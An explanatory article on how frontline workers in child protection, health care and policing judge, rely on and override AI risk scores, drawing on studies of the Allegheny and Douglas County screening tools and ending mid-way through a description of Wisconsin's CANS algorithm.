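# Staff trust in AI decision-support tools: how frontline workers judge, use and override them

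## What decision-support tools do and what trust in them means

A decision-support tool is software that gives a worker a score, recommendation, summary or answer and leaves the decision to the worker. Agencies have introduced these tools in child protection, benefits offices, courts, policing and health care, usually where a small staff handles many cases, each with more records than anyone has time to read. Most tools learn statistical patterns from past cases. Newer ones use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can produce text of their own. The tools' users are frontline workers such as caseworkers, call screeners, nurses and police officers, who deal directly with the people a decision affects and have some discretion over it.

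Staff trust matters in practice because workers can trust these tools too much or too little. In child protection, a worker who follows an inaccurate score may send investigators to a family that did not need them, and one who dismisses an accurate score may leave a child in danger. Child protection is the running example here because researchers have studied one hotline, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (Pittsburgh and its suburbs), unusually closely.

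### What the worker sees

A risk score ranks a case high or low, and a flag marks it as worth a look, but neither shows the worker what to do next. In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested state benefit, so that officials can review whether the payments are correct. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, staff still make every decision on the claims that the model selects. Selection for review is weak evidence of guilt, since the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group with doubts about the scheme, found that only 21 percent of reviews turn up a payment error.

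Some tools go further and recommend an action. Allegheny County's tool does this at the two ends of its scale. For the riskiest reports, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software presets the decision to "screen in", which means that the county will investigate (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). (To screen out is to close a report without an investigation.) A supervisor can change the setting. The county also uses a score to help ration places in mental health housing. According to the department, people whose score is unlikely to win them a place soon hear about other services instead of sitting on a long waiting list, so the score is almost a recommendation.

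The third kind of output is AI-written text, such as a draft case note, a summary of a long file, or an answer to a question about eligibility rules. Evidence about who uses which tools is patchy. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *2025 Allegheny County Local Government Case Competition* (2026) includes a student team's claim that agencies across the United States already use Binti's tools for drafting case notes and summarising narratives. The team made this claim in a pitch for the county to adopt the tools, so it isn't a research finding.

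Some of these outputs are much easier for a worker to check on the spot than others. A caseworker can compare a draft note with her own memory of the visit, but nobody can check a forecast about the next two years until those years have passed.

### Why a tool's effect runs through the worker

The standard account of frontline discretion comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His street-level bureaucrats are teachers, police officers, social workers and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have wide discretion in how they treat them. Managers can't remove that discretion by writing more rules, because situations vary too much for rules to foresee and workers have to respond to each person individually. These workers also never have enough time to meet demand, so they invent shortcuts for rationing services and sorting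 cases. Lipsky concluded that such habits, added up over thousands of cases, become the policy the public actually gets.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes an episode much like those in Lipsky's book. In late 2017 the county's call screeners, short-staffed and facing more calls than usual, stopped following the full procedure. Before running the risk tool, they began sorting reports into three piles: serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. Some reports in the third pile turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores. The model had not changed, but it had no effect on those families in the meantime because staff had made the real decision before the score existed. No frontline manager reported the change in procedure.

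The law also determines when staff have discretion. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), in Pennsylvania the county must investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's substance use, which fall under "general protective services". These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received in 2017. The tool can make a difference only to these reports, and only if it changes somebody's mind. However, Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to fit a score.

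### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county began using the tool in August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which ran until November 2018. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues later watched screeners and supervisors use the tool for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022).

Someone such as a teacher or relative calls the hotline. The screener records the allegation, identifies the children and adults in the household, and looks through the county's records on them. Then the screener runs the tool with one click. The tool uses administrative data the county links from 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and county jail bookings. It weighs more than 100 factors for each child. If the county has nothing on the household beyond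 facts like age and address, the tool gives no score. This happened with about one report in ten in April 2017.

In the first version, two logistic regression models turned those factors into probabilities. Each model multiplied every factor by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1. One estimated the chance that the child would be living outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if it did not. The developers then converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 by dividing cases into twenty equal bands. A score of 20 means that the child ranks in the riskiest 5% of cases, not that removal is certain or twenty times more likely than at a score of 1.

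The screener saw a single number, the highest score that any child on the report received from either model. Suppose a report involved two children. The first scored 12 for placement outside the home and 9 for a repeat report, and the second scored 14 and 19. The screener would see 19, a high score, but no "mandatory screen-in" label, because that label appeared only when at least one child had a placement score of 18 or more. The county set that threshold to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury.

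The screener makes a recommendation, and the case goes to a supervisor with the score and a written report. To screen out a case with the mandatory label, the supervisor has to go through an override process and document the reason. An override is any decision that goes against the tool's recommendation. Accounts differ slightly on who makes the final decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the call worker decides but needs a supervisor's approval to screen out a mandatory case, whereas the county and Kawakami and colleagues say the supervisor makes every final decision. In both accounts staff could override the label, and the county itself puts "mandatory" in quotation marks. Between December 2016 and November 2018, staff sent 61 percent of the "mandatory" reports for investigation.

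If the county investigates, the investigator never sees the score. Families and their lawyers aren't allowed to know it either, according to an Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center's site.

The county has since rebuilt the tool. It dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, partly because a repeat report is only loosely connected with serious abuse, and partly because screeners became less likely to think the model's high-scoring cases needed investigation. It also changed what appears on the screen.

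| Description | What the tool predicts | High end of the scale | Low end of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, August 2016 to November 2018 | Placement outside the home, and a repeat report, each within two years | "Mandatory screen-in" label at a placement score of 18 or more | No special rule |
| Second version, as of April 2019 | Placement outside the home within two years | "High-risk protocol" above 17 if any child is under 16 | "Low-risk protocol" below 11 if every child is at least 12 |
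| County's account of April 2024 | Court-ordered removal from home within two years | "High-risk protocol", in place of a number, at 18 to 20 if any child is under 16 | "Low-risk protocol" at 1 to 12 if every child is at least 7 |

The tool still appears to be in use in 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it in the present tense on an undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and one of the student proposals that the county published in April 2026 treats it as an existing system. The thresholds may have changed again since the 2024 account, which is the latest detailed description of what screeners see.

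The county's own descriptions of the score differ. The web page presents it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 account gives the prediction target, the outcome the developers built the tool to predict, as removal from home by a judge, but a child can come to harm without any court stepping in. The screener has to decide whether this particular allegation calls for an investigation now, which is a different question from either.

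### Trust, reliance and reliability

Most research on trust in machines goes back to John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help a person reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. A worker who could verify every output, or had nothing to lose from an error, would not need to trust the tool. For a frontline worker, trust is therefore a willingness to depend on a tool when its output may be wrong and the worker cannot fully check it.

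Reliance is behaviour in which the worker lets the tool's output change or settle the decision. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the fair criticism that many studies treat following a tool's advice as the same as trusting it.

Even agreement with a tool is weaker evidence of reliance than it looks, because staff might have made the same decision without it. When its developers applied the Allegheny model to cases from before it existed, they found that screeners had screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have screened in. The screeners had therefore agreed with the model on the other three in four without being able to rely on it.

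Workers can also trust a tool without relying on it. For example, a tool might apply the high-risk protocol to a report about a 15-year-old who keeps missing school and whose family has a thick child protection file. A supervisor may believe the forecast completely and still screen the report out because she thinks an investigation is the wrong response to truancy. The county gives a similar reason, among others, for why staff so often depart from the protocol: many of the high-scoring children are older, and the allegations do not feel like abuse or neglect to the screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the general point that a worker may trust the tool's estimate of risk even when the decision does not depend on that risk.

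Workers can also follow a tool they don't trust. Some of the screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. In its own summary of those interviews, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that these experiences undermined the screeners' trust in the tool. A manager who saw only a record of their decisions could easily mistake their compliance for trust.

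A tool's reliability is how often, and in which kinds of case, its output is correct. The county put the first version's accuracy in predicting placement at 70 percent, but this figure is an "area under the curve". If you pick at random one child who was later placed outside the home and one who was not, the first has the higher score about 70 percent of the time (a coin toss would give 50). This is different from being right about 70 children in 100. The second version reached 76 percent overall, with about 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for other children. So even on this one measure, reliability varied by version and by group of children.

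Calibrated trust is high where the tool is reliable and low where it is not, so having the right level of trust on average is not enough. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 cases where the family has a long file and in 60 of 100 where the file is thin, and the office sees equal numbers of both. A worker who treats every output as 75 percent reliable is correct on average, but she trusts the tool too little on long files and too much on thin ones. Lee and See used "calibration" for the overall match between trust and capability, "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether that trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment rather than to the system as a whole.

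### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Over-reliance is following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe what a person did in a given case. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that may explain that behaviour.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone acts on a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. At a hotline, an error of commission would be sending investigators because the score was 19, even though the caller's account shows that the records behind the score are out of date. An error of omission would be overlooking a worrying detail because the score was 4. Errors of omission are probably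 harder to catch, since a report that nobody investigates leaves little evidence to examine.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. A single decision to override or agree with a tool isn't enough to show aversion or bias, because the worker may have a good reason for it, as the supervisor with the truancy report did.

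Which tendency is stronger may depend on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that the research on automation bias comes largely from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists and a careful person could in principle find it. The research on aversion comes mostly from forecasting tasks, such as predicting students' grades, sales, or whether a defendant will appear for trial. Hotline screening is also forecasting, and some of its errors are unavoidable. Even an excellent model will give high scores to some children who are never removed from home, and a screener who hears about one of them learns very little about how accurate the model is for other children.

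## How staff form a view of a tool's reliability

A screener can't wait two years to find out whether today's forecast was right, so she judges the tool against her own view of the case. She forms that view from the file, then compares it with the score and looks for an explanation if they differ. Over hundreds of cases, these comparisons shape her opinion of the tool. The problem is that she is mostly checking whether the tool agrees with her, and only occasionally whether it was right about what happened to the family.

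The closest record of this process comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Wildeman and three co-authors studied transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. Unlike interviews, the transcripts capture what caseworkers said while they were deciding. The county was running a randomised trial of a new tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, so only some teams saw its scores. The tool used 460 pieces of information from child welfare and public benefits records to produce a score from 1 to 20, which ranked the chance that a child would enter out-of-home care within two years.

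### Forming a view before seeing the score

In Douglas County, teams reviewed the family's earlier contact with child protection and the courts, read the new report, and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the tool were supposed to open the score only after that discussion, and then take it into account in their final decision. On average, teams spent about three minutes on the history, four and a half on the report and just under three on the discussion, so those with the tool had spent about ten minutes on a case before seeing the score.

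This order keeps the score from influencing how the team reads the report. It also means the team sees the score as a challenge to what several colleagues have just decided.

Caseworkers often guessed the tool's score before they looked at it. One caseworker guessed 8 and then learned that the score was 15. The caseworker asked whether the family had much history, heard that it wasn't too bad, and stuck with 8. Screeners in Allegheny County also guessed scores, and one told Kawakami and colleagues that they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be".

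A worker who guesses the score compares the tool's score with both her guess and the decision she would make. One Douglas County caseworker knew that a family with 29 earlier entries on its record would get a high score. But a worker can expect a high score and still think the new report needs no investigation, as the supervisor with the truancy report did.

### Comparing the score with that view

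When the score matched the team's decision, caseworkers accepted it, remarking that it made sense or sounded about right, and moved on. The researchers found no case of anyone criticising a matching score.

Mid-range scores frustrated caseworkers. One team couldn't decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation, so they opened the score and found an 8, which didn't seem to help. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third described mid-range scores as useless. A team has to decide whether to investigate, and a 12 doesn't clearly support either choice.

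But the 8 was more informative than the team realised. At the time, children scoring below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of entering out-of-home care within two years. The screen showed these percentages beside the score, but caseworkers discussed only the score. They seem to have read an 8 out of 20 as "a bit below average, could go either way", although the tool estimated that removal was very unlikely. A team could have picked a percentage above which it would lean towards investigating, but no team did. Wildeman and colleagues add that the percentages differed only moderately across the middle of the scale, so the difference between a 10 and a 12, for example, may not have meant much.

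A score that contradicted the team rarely changed the outcome, and the researchers found only two decisions that a high score reversed. In one, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker went back to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, a team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, one caseworker was no longer comfortable closing it, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed merging the two. Both changes increased scrutiny of the family.

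The researchers also tested whether higher scores went with more decisions to investigate and found no significant association (logistic regression coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). Each extra point on the scale went with about 2 percent lower odds of an investigation, but if there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong 72 percent of the time.

This number deserves little weight on its own. The standard error is large enough that the data are also compatible with odds of investigation roughly three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Staff can also agree with a score without relying on it, so neither an association nor the lack of one would establish whether scores influenced them. The transcripts are much better evidence because they show people keeping or changing their minds.

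These findings date from soon after one county introduced the tool, and they come from teams that decide by consensus. A screener working alone at a busy hotline might respond differently. The county has also updated the tool since.

### Explaining the gap

Scores that contradicted a team got the most discussion, and caseworkers spent nearly all of it on what might be wrong with the tool.

Caseworkers often blamed the tool's reliance on families' past records. In one case, a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker thought the score would have been a 1 if the family had had no record, because the tool didn't account for the injury. In another, a team closed a report that had scored 19 because the worrying entries were old and the agency had already investigated them. Caseworkers also suspected that the tool gave too much weight to particular facts. In one report,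 the parents had been sober for two weeks, and the team attributed the high score to "the alcohol".

Other explanations relied on details that were not in any database. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent the child didn't stay with overnight, rather than the step-parent in the home where the child was staying. Caseworkers justified four decisions to close a report by noting that the family was already in touch with a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor.

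Some of the staff's explanations were correct. The county had told them in a three-hour training session that the score didn't reflect the current report, so a low score was no evidence about a new injury. Other explanations were guesswork. Staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score because they saw it in the family's history, but the tool didn't use parents' criminal records. One caseworker explained a low score by saying that the family had only a drink-driving charge in its past, but the tool had no access to that charge. Several caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know which records went into the score.

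Wildeman and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool among caseworkers, who paid attention to very high and very low scores. They discussed the score, but usually came back to their original judgment.

### How workers teach themselves about the tool

In Allegheny County, staff developed most of their explanations of the tool through trial and error. Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors, asking them to think aloud as they worked and interviewing them afterwards. The researchers observed 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation using the tool. They also watched two supervisors make another 14 decisions. Because they saw so few decisions, their findings rely mostly on the interviews, which are better evidence of what staff believed than of how often those beliefs changed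 a decision.

The tool had been running for about five years by then, but most staff knew very little about how it worked. This was partly deliberate, because its designers worried that screeners who understood the model could adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. So staff learned what they could by guessing scores, discussing surprising ones in their open-plan office, and running small experiments. For example, a worker might run the tool without a relative, then again with them, to see how much that relative's records affected the score.

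That experiment is sensible but hard to interpret. Leaving out a father removes his records and also leaves fewer people on the report, and the model used both. The result also applies only to that family. A screener could easily learn that this father added five points and wrongly conclude that fathers with records generally do.

Staff sometimes corrected a mistaken belief by experimenting with the tool. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then took a case with an old truancy allegation, added new allegations of neglect and a caregiver's substance use, re-ran it, and saw the score go up.

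Staff sometimes could not make sense of the results. One supervisor ran the tool several times on what seemed to be the same information and saw the score drop from 14 to 7. There may have been an ordinary reason, such as a changed record, but the supervisor had no way to find it. Experiences like this led some staff to consider the tool unreliable or oversensitive. One screener said that using it without knowing what data went into it was like having religious faith.

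Kawakami and colleagues checked four common beliefs against the model's documentation.

| Feature of the report | What staff believed | How the model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports about the family | More reports raise the score | More reports did raise it |
| Contact with public services | More contact raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the county had dropped welfare records in 2018 |
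| People on the report | More people raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Age of the child | Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |

This is a pretty good record for guesswork, but the errors could matter. For example, a screener might discount a high score for a family with six children because she thinks big families inflate the score, when the number of children had actually lowered it. She would then be correcting in the wrong direction.

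Staff also had no reliable sense of how much each factor counted. One screener said she constantly assumed that one particular factor must be driving the score. A screener who knows that a long history raises the score still can't judge how much of the score to ignore unless she knows whether that history adds one point or ten.

### Why a useful tool can look wrong most of the time

Some workers do soon find out what happened, but they face a different problem. Even when a tool is useful, nearly all of its alarms can be false if the event it warns about is rare.

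Suppose a hospital uses an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 20 of its next 1,000 patients will develop it. The alert has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning it flags 80 percent of patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning it raises no flag for 90 percent of patients without sepsis.

| | Will develop sepsis | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
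| Flag | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No flag | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The alert is right about 898 of the 1,000 patients, or 90 percent, but nurses experience it through its 114 flags, of which only 16, or 14 percent, are right. Nobody notices the 882 patients it correctly left alone. If the flags are independent, a nurse who responds to ten of them has about a one-in-five chance of finding no sepsis.

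A nurse who thinks "this thing is nearly always wrong" is right about the sepsis flags but could still be making a mistake by ignoring them. A flagged patient is seven times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient (14 percent against 2 percent), which may well justify a quick check.

The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on how common the condition is. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, the same alert would raise 240 flags, and nurses would find 160 of them, or two in three, to be right. Staff on wards with different sepsis rates could therefore form opposite opinions of the same software, even though both groups describe their experience accurately.

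Child protection has the same problem in a less visible form. In Douglas County, a child with the top score of 20 had only a 35 percent chance of entering out-of-home care within two years, so anyone who treated a 20 as a prediction of removal would be wrong in 65 cases out of 100. The score would still be useful, because that chance was at least seven times that of a child scoring below 9. However, a caseworker could only discover this by following dozens of families for two years. Until then, a high score on a report that doesn't worry her feels like a false alarm.

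### What seeing errors does to confidence

People seem to judge an algorithm more harshly than a person who makes the same mistake. In the best-known study of this, *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie a reward to an algorithm's future forecasts or to a human's. Participants who had already seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same error.

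The finding in *Algorithm Aversion* is about how people respond after they have watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes. It is often misread as showing that humans dislike algorithms in general. Participants also had a cruder choice than frontline workers do, because they had to pick one forecaster or the other, whereas a nurse can take a flag seriously for one patient and ignore it for the next.

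Still, a nurse who sees six false alarms for every real case will probably end up trusting the alert less than she should if each false alarm lowers her trust more than the same mistake by a colleague would.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, examined whether an AI assistant gains trust by catching a human adviser's mistakes. Their 157 participants played students who needed a course schedule from the adviser. In some versions of the task the adviser missed an invalid course, and in some of those the AI assistant caught the mistake. Every participant got a valid schedule in the end. The adviser's errors reduced trust in the adviser, but catching them didn't earn the AI assistant any significant extra trust. The experiment could have missed a modest gain, since each of the six versions had only about 26 participants.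 It also studied people receiving advice, not staff using a tool. If something similar happens at work, a tool might lose trust with each visible failure and regain little when it catches something a colleague missed.

A survey of 76 child welfare legal professionals in the United States, run between September 2024 and February 2025, asked about hypothetical AI tools with different stated error rates. Most respondents wanted high accuracy, and trust rose most with accuracy among women and more experienced attorneys. But reading an error rate is very different from dealing with the errors at work. A nurse might accept "90 percent specificity" on paper and then lose patience with the tool when she answers her sixth false alarm of the night.

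### Is it a bias to discount a score you disagree with?

Workers who accept every score they agree with and dispute all the others seem to show typical confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what you already think. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested for this in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers.

The officers read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place fitted their professional judgement. For the cash machine robbery, this was the place near the highway, because officers said these robbers almost always escape by fast car. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Average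 trust was about 5.3 when the recommendation fitted their judgement. When it didn't, trust was 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, but the effect of explanations wasn't statistically significant. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also somewhat more likely to follow it.

In an experiment by Selten and colleagues, officers trusted recommendations that contradicted their own view about half a point less than those that confirmed it, but still rated them above the midpoint of the scale. The paper's conclusion that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought is therefore too strong. More importantly, the experiment didn't establish which of the two places was the right one, so it doesn't show whether the officers were wrong to trust the contradictory recommendations less.

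Staff who trust a tool less when it disagrees with them may well be right to do so. Suppose that a screener and a tool each make the correct yes-or-no decision in 80 cases out of 100, and that their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will both be right in 64 cases and both be wrong in 4. They will disagree in the other 32, and the tool will be right in half of those. The tool is therefore right in 94 percent of the cases where they agree, but in only 50 percent of those where they disagree. Even a screener with no bias towards her own judgment should trust the tool less when it disagrees with her.

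How often the tool is right when it and the worker disagree depends on how good her own judgement is. If she is right in only 70 cases out of 100, they disagree in 38, and the tool is right in 24 of those (63 percent). She would then do better to go with the tool whenever they disagree, unless she knows something specific about the case. A worker who overrates her own judgement will feel just as justified as one who doesn't, and she can't tell from the comparison alone whether she is overrating herself.

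Agreement between staff and a tool is stronger evidence if their mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful in child protection. Douglas County's teams had just read the family's child protection history when they opened a score based largely on the same kind of records. If an old allegation was false, it could mislead both the team and the tool. Their agreement is then weaker evidence than it feels, because the score partly repeats information the team has already read.

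Workers can have a very strong case for discounting a score when they have extra information that explains why a usual sign of risk doesn't indicate risk in a particular case. Allegheny staff told Kawakami and colleagues about a high score that seemed to come mainly from a child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They had no other evidence of immediate danger, so they overrode the score. They also knew of parents in custody disputes who kept reporting each other, which raised the number of reports and therefore the score.

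It's much weaker to say that a score is high "only because of the history". The model gives weight to a family's history because, in past cases, it helped to predict removal. A worker who subtracts it again needs a reason to think that this family is different. (She may also object that removal is the wrong thing to predict, but then her quarrel is with the tool's purpose and not its accuracy.)

The Douglas County transcripts still contain a fairly clear sign of bias. Caseworkers dismissed unwelcome scores on the grounds that the tool took no account of the current report. The same was true of the scores they liked, but no one brought it up when a low score supported a decision to close a case. If the missing information were the real reason for discounting scores, caseworkers should have discounted many of the scores they agreed with too.

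A good reason to ignore one score doesn't justify dismissing the tool altogether. The case of the jailed father shows that the tool can go wrong when a relative on the report has no contact with the child. A screener who remembers why the score was wrong knows when to be careful. If she remembers only that the tool got it badly wrong, she will also distrust its scores for families where everyone on the report lives in the house, even though the same problem doesn't apply to them.

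A worker's own view of a case can also reflect prejudice. Selten and colleagues cite earlier experimental work showing that decision-makers are more likely to trust AI recommendations that fit their existing stereotypes, a pattern researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to software. At a hotline, selective adherence would mean that staff accept a high score for one family and question it for another, with a plausible explanation each time.

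## Why staff decline to back a tool

Workers who doubt a tool rarely refuse to use it. They are more likely to open the score and then do what they had already planned, as Douglas County's teams nearly always did when the score contradicted them. Others use the tool only as a formality, but this doesn't prove they distrust it. In late 2017, Allegheny County's screeners sorted reports by hand before running the tool to cope with their workload.

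If a tool depends on answers that staff type in, they can change the answers until they get the result they want. Caseworkers in Wisconsin did this to raise payments to foster parents.

Other objections are public. In 2020, students in England protested against an algorithm that had assigned A-level grades to pupils who couldn't sit their exams during the pandemic. Public servants later told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI, that agencies had shelved several other AI projects as a result. Parker (2025), in *Why public legitimacy for AI in the public sector*, attributes the shelving to anxiety about public trust, but doesn't say whether any frontline staff had asked managers to stop the projects.

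Workers also object collectively. In April 2024 members of the California Nurses Association, a union, demonstrated outside Kaiser Permanente's San Francisco hospital over the company's use of AI, which they said put patients at risk.

Managers can easily miss resistance that is quieter than open protest. In Wisconsin, staff sometimes altered a child's scores so that the tool would recommend the placement they could actually get. Anyone checking the records would have concluded that staff were following the tool closely.

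### Output that a worker can't defend

The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing *Learn Fast and Build Things* (2025) found that some frontline professionals were reluctant to use AI tools "where they do not see them as defensible and legitimate" (reported in Allott, *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds*, 2025). The briefing draws on more than 30 of the institute's own publications, which, according to Parker's *‘Radical reimagining’* (2025), range from legal reviews and opinion surveys to case studies of people at work. That breadth makes it credible that this reluctance exists, but doesn't show how common it is.

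"Defensible" and "legitimate" are different requirements. A worker can defend an output if she can give a reason for it when challenged. An output is legitimate if she thinks the agency should be using it in this way at all, and a legal tool can fail that test.

One social worker's account shows both problems. She was using OneView, a system that identifies families who may need help from children's services. She asked about calling a family it had flagged when there had been no incident: "we pick up the phone, what do we actually say to them?"

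Even if OneView were right about nine families in ten, she would still have to explain to a parent why the council was calling. A hotline screener is in a stronger position, because somebody has made an allegation that an investigator can put to the family.

Risk scores are also hard to defend in court. A score describes what happened to other families with similar records, but a judge wants evidence about the family in the case. In Wisconsin, judges decide whether a foster child goes home, and caseworkers make recommendations to the district attorney's office. A caseworker who based a recommendation on a score would have to justify it to lawyers, usually without any training in statistics.

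Colleagues can also be hard to convince. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 caseworkers, supervisors and leaders in two counties, then checked their findings in focus groups with 39 people. Supervisors opened the tool's prediction in team meetings, where the group weighed it against the report and the family's history. Staff said they had a limited understanding of the tool and found it difficult to use in group decisions, but they considered it a compelling source of extra information, and supervisors were especially positive. Staff may therefore value a tool as a prompt for discussion but be unwilling to base a decision on it.

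### A tool that predicts something else

Staff in those two counties also complained that the tool didn't match the content of the report or the decision the law required them to make. Allegheny's tool has the same problem, since it predicts whether a child will be removed from home, not whether the current allegation needs an investigation.

This mismatch between the prediction target and the decision would matter even if the predictions were perfect. Suppose a hotline receives 100 reports. Twenty involve a child who is in danger now, and 20 involve a child whom a court will remove within two years, but only ten children are in both groups. A tool that predicted removal without error would flag 20 reports. Ten of those would involve a child in no immediate danger, and the tool would miss ten children who were in danger. A screener could correctly say that half of its flags were wrong for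 her decision, even though the developer could correctly say that it predicted removal perfectly.

The children in most immediate danger and the children most likely to enter care can be different children. A toddler with a new injury may come from a family with almost no records, and may never be removed because the adult who caused the injury has moved out. A teenager with years of reports may well enter care eventually, although the latest report is about missed school.

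The mismatch is a good reason for screeners not to let the score settle the decision, but they should still consider it. Neglect often builds up over years, and a screener who looks only at today's allegation can treat the sixth report as though it were the first. An estimate of long-term risk adds information the caller can't provide.

The Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), an older risk assessment adopted by over 30 American states, had the same fault. Caseworkers rated a family's risks from 0 to 5 on a form meant to estimate the long-term chance that abuse would recur or that somebody would report the family again. But according to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, caseworkers were concentrating on whether abuse had happened and whether the child was at risk now. The study compared WARM ratings with caseworkers' notes on the same families in 2,000 Washington state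 cases. Earlier researchers had already converted the notes into numbers.

| Risk | Notes described a risk, but WARM recorded none | Notes described no risk, but WARM recorded moderate risk or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's difficult behaviour | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

The first column of figures is a share of the cases where the notes described that risk, and the second is a share of those where they described none. So when a caseworker's notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no such risk almost a third of the time. That could matter a great deal, because families with an overall rating of 2 or below got a lighter investigation that didn't require anyone to meet the child.

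These percentages don't measure WARM's accuracy. The same caseworker filled in the form and wrote the notes, and the two can differ for good reason. For example, she might give a high rating because sexual abuse had occurred, but write in her notes that there was no continuing danger because the mother was now protecting the child. The form has no space for that explanation, so a model trained only on the ratings would never receive it.

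The ratings also reflected caseworkers' impressions of parents. In a statistical model of overall risk, the strongest predictor was how well the parents cooperated with the agency (odds ratio 1.52). A parent may refuse to cooperate because she has something to hide or because she dislikes the caseworker. If developers train a tool on these ratings, its risk scores may partly reflect earlier caseworkers' irritation with parents, so later caseworkers have reason to distrust them.

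Adding caseworkers' notes to risk scores doesn't necessarily improve predictions. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) trained models on risk assessment scores, with and without the notes, to predict how children who didn't return to their birth parents would eventually leave care. The scores failed to predict this, which supports staff who doubt them, but the models that included notes failed too. Notes can help staff understand a family's situation without making its future easier to forecast. The study examined only one outcome, so it doesn't show whether scores are useful at a hotline.

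### Tools that make work

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) gives the best account of staff altering a tool's inputs. The researchers spent two years studying a non-profit that provides child welfare services under contract to the state of Wisconsin. One of them sat in on 80 meetings, and they interviewed 20 staff.

The tool at the centre of the trouble began as a questionnaire called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS). It has 104 items, and its designers wanted to help the people around a child discuss what the child needed. The state later attached an algorithm to it. Caseworkers score the child using information from the foster parents, and the algorithm then does three things:

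1. It recommends mental health services.
2. It assigns a level of foster care from 1 to 5, with better-trained foster parents at the higher levels.
3. It sets the rate that the state pays the foster parents.

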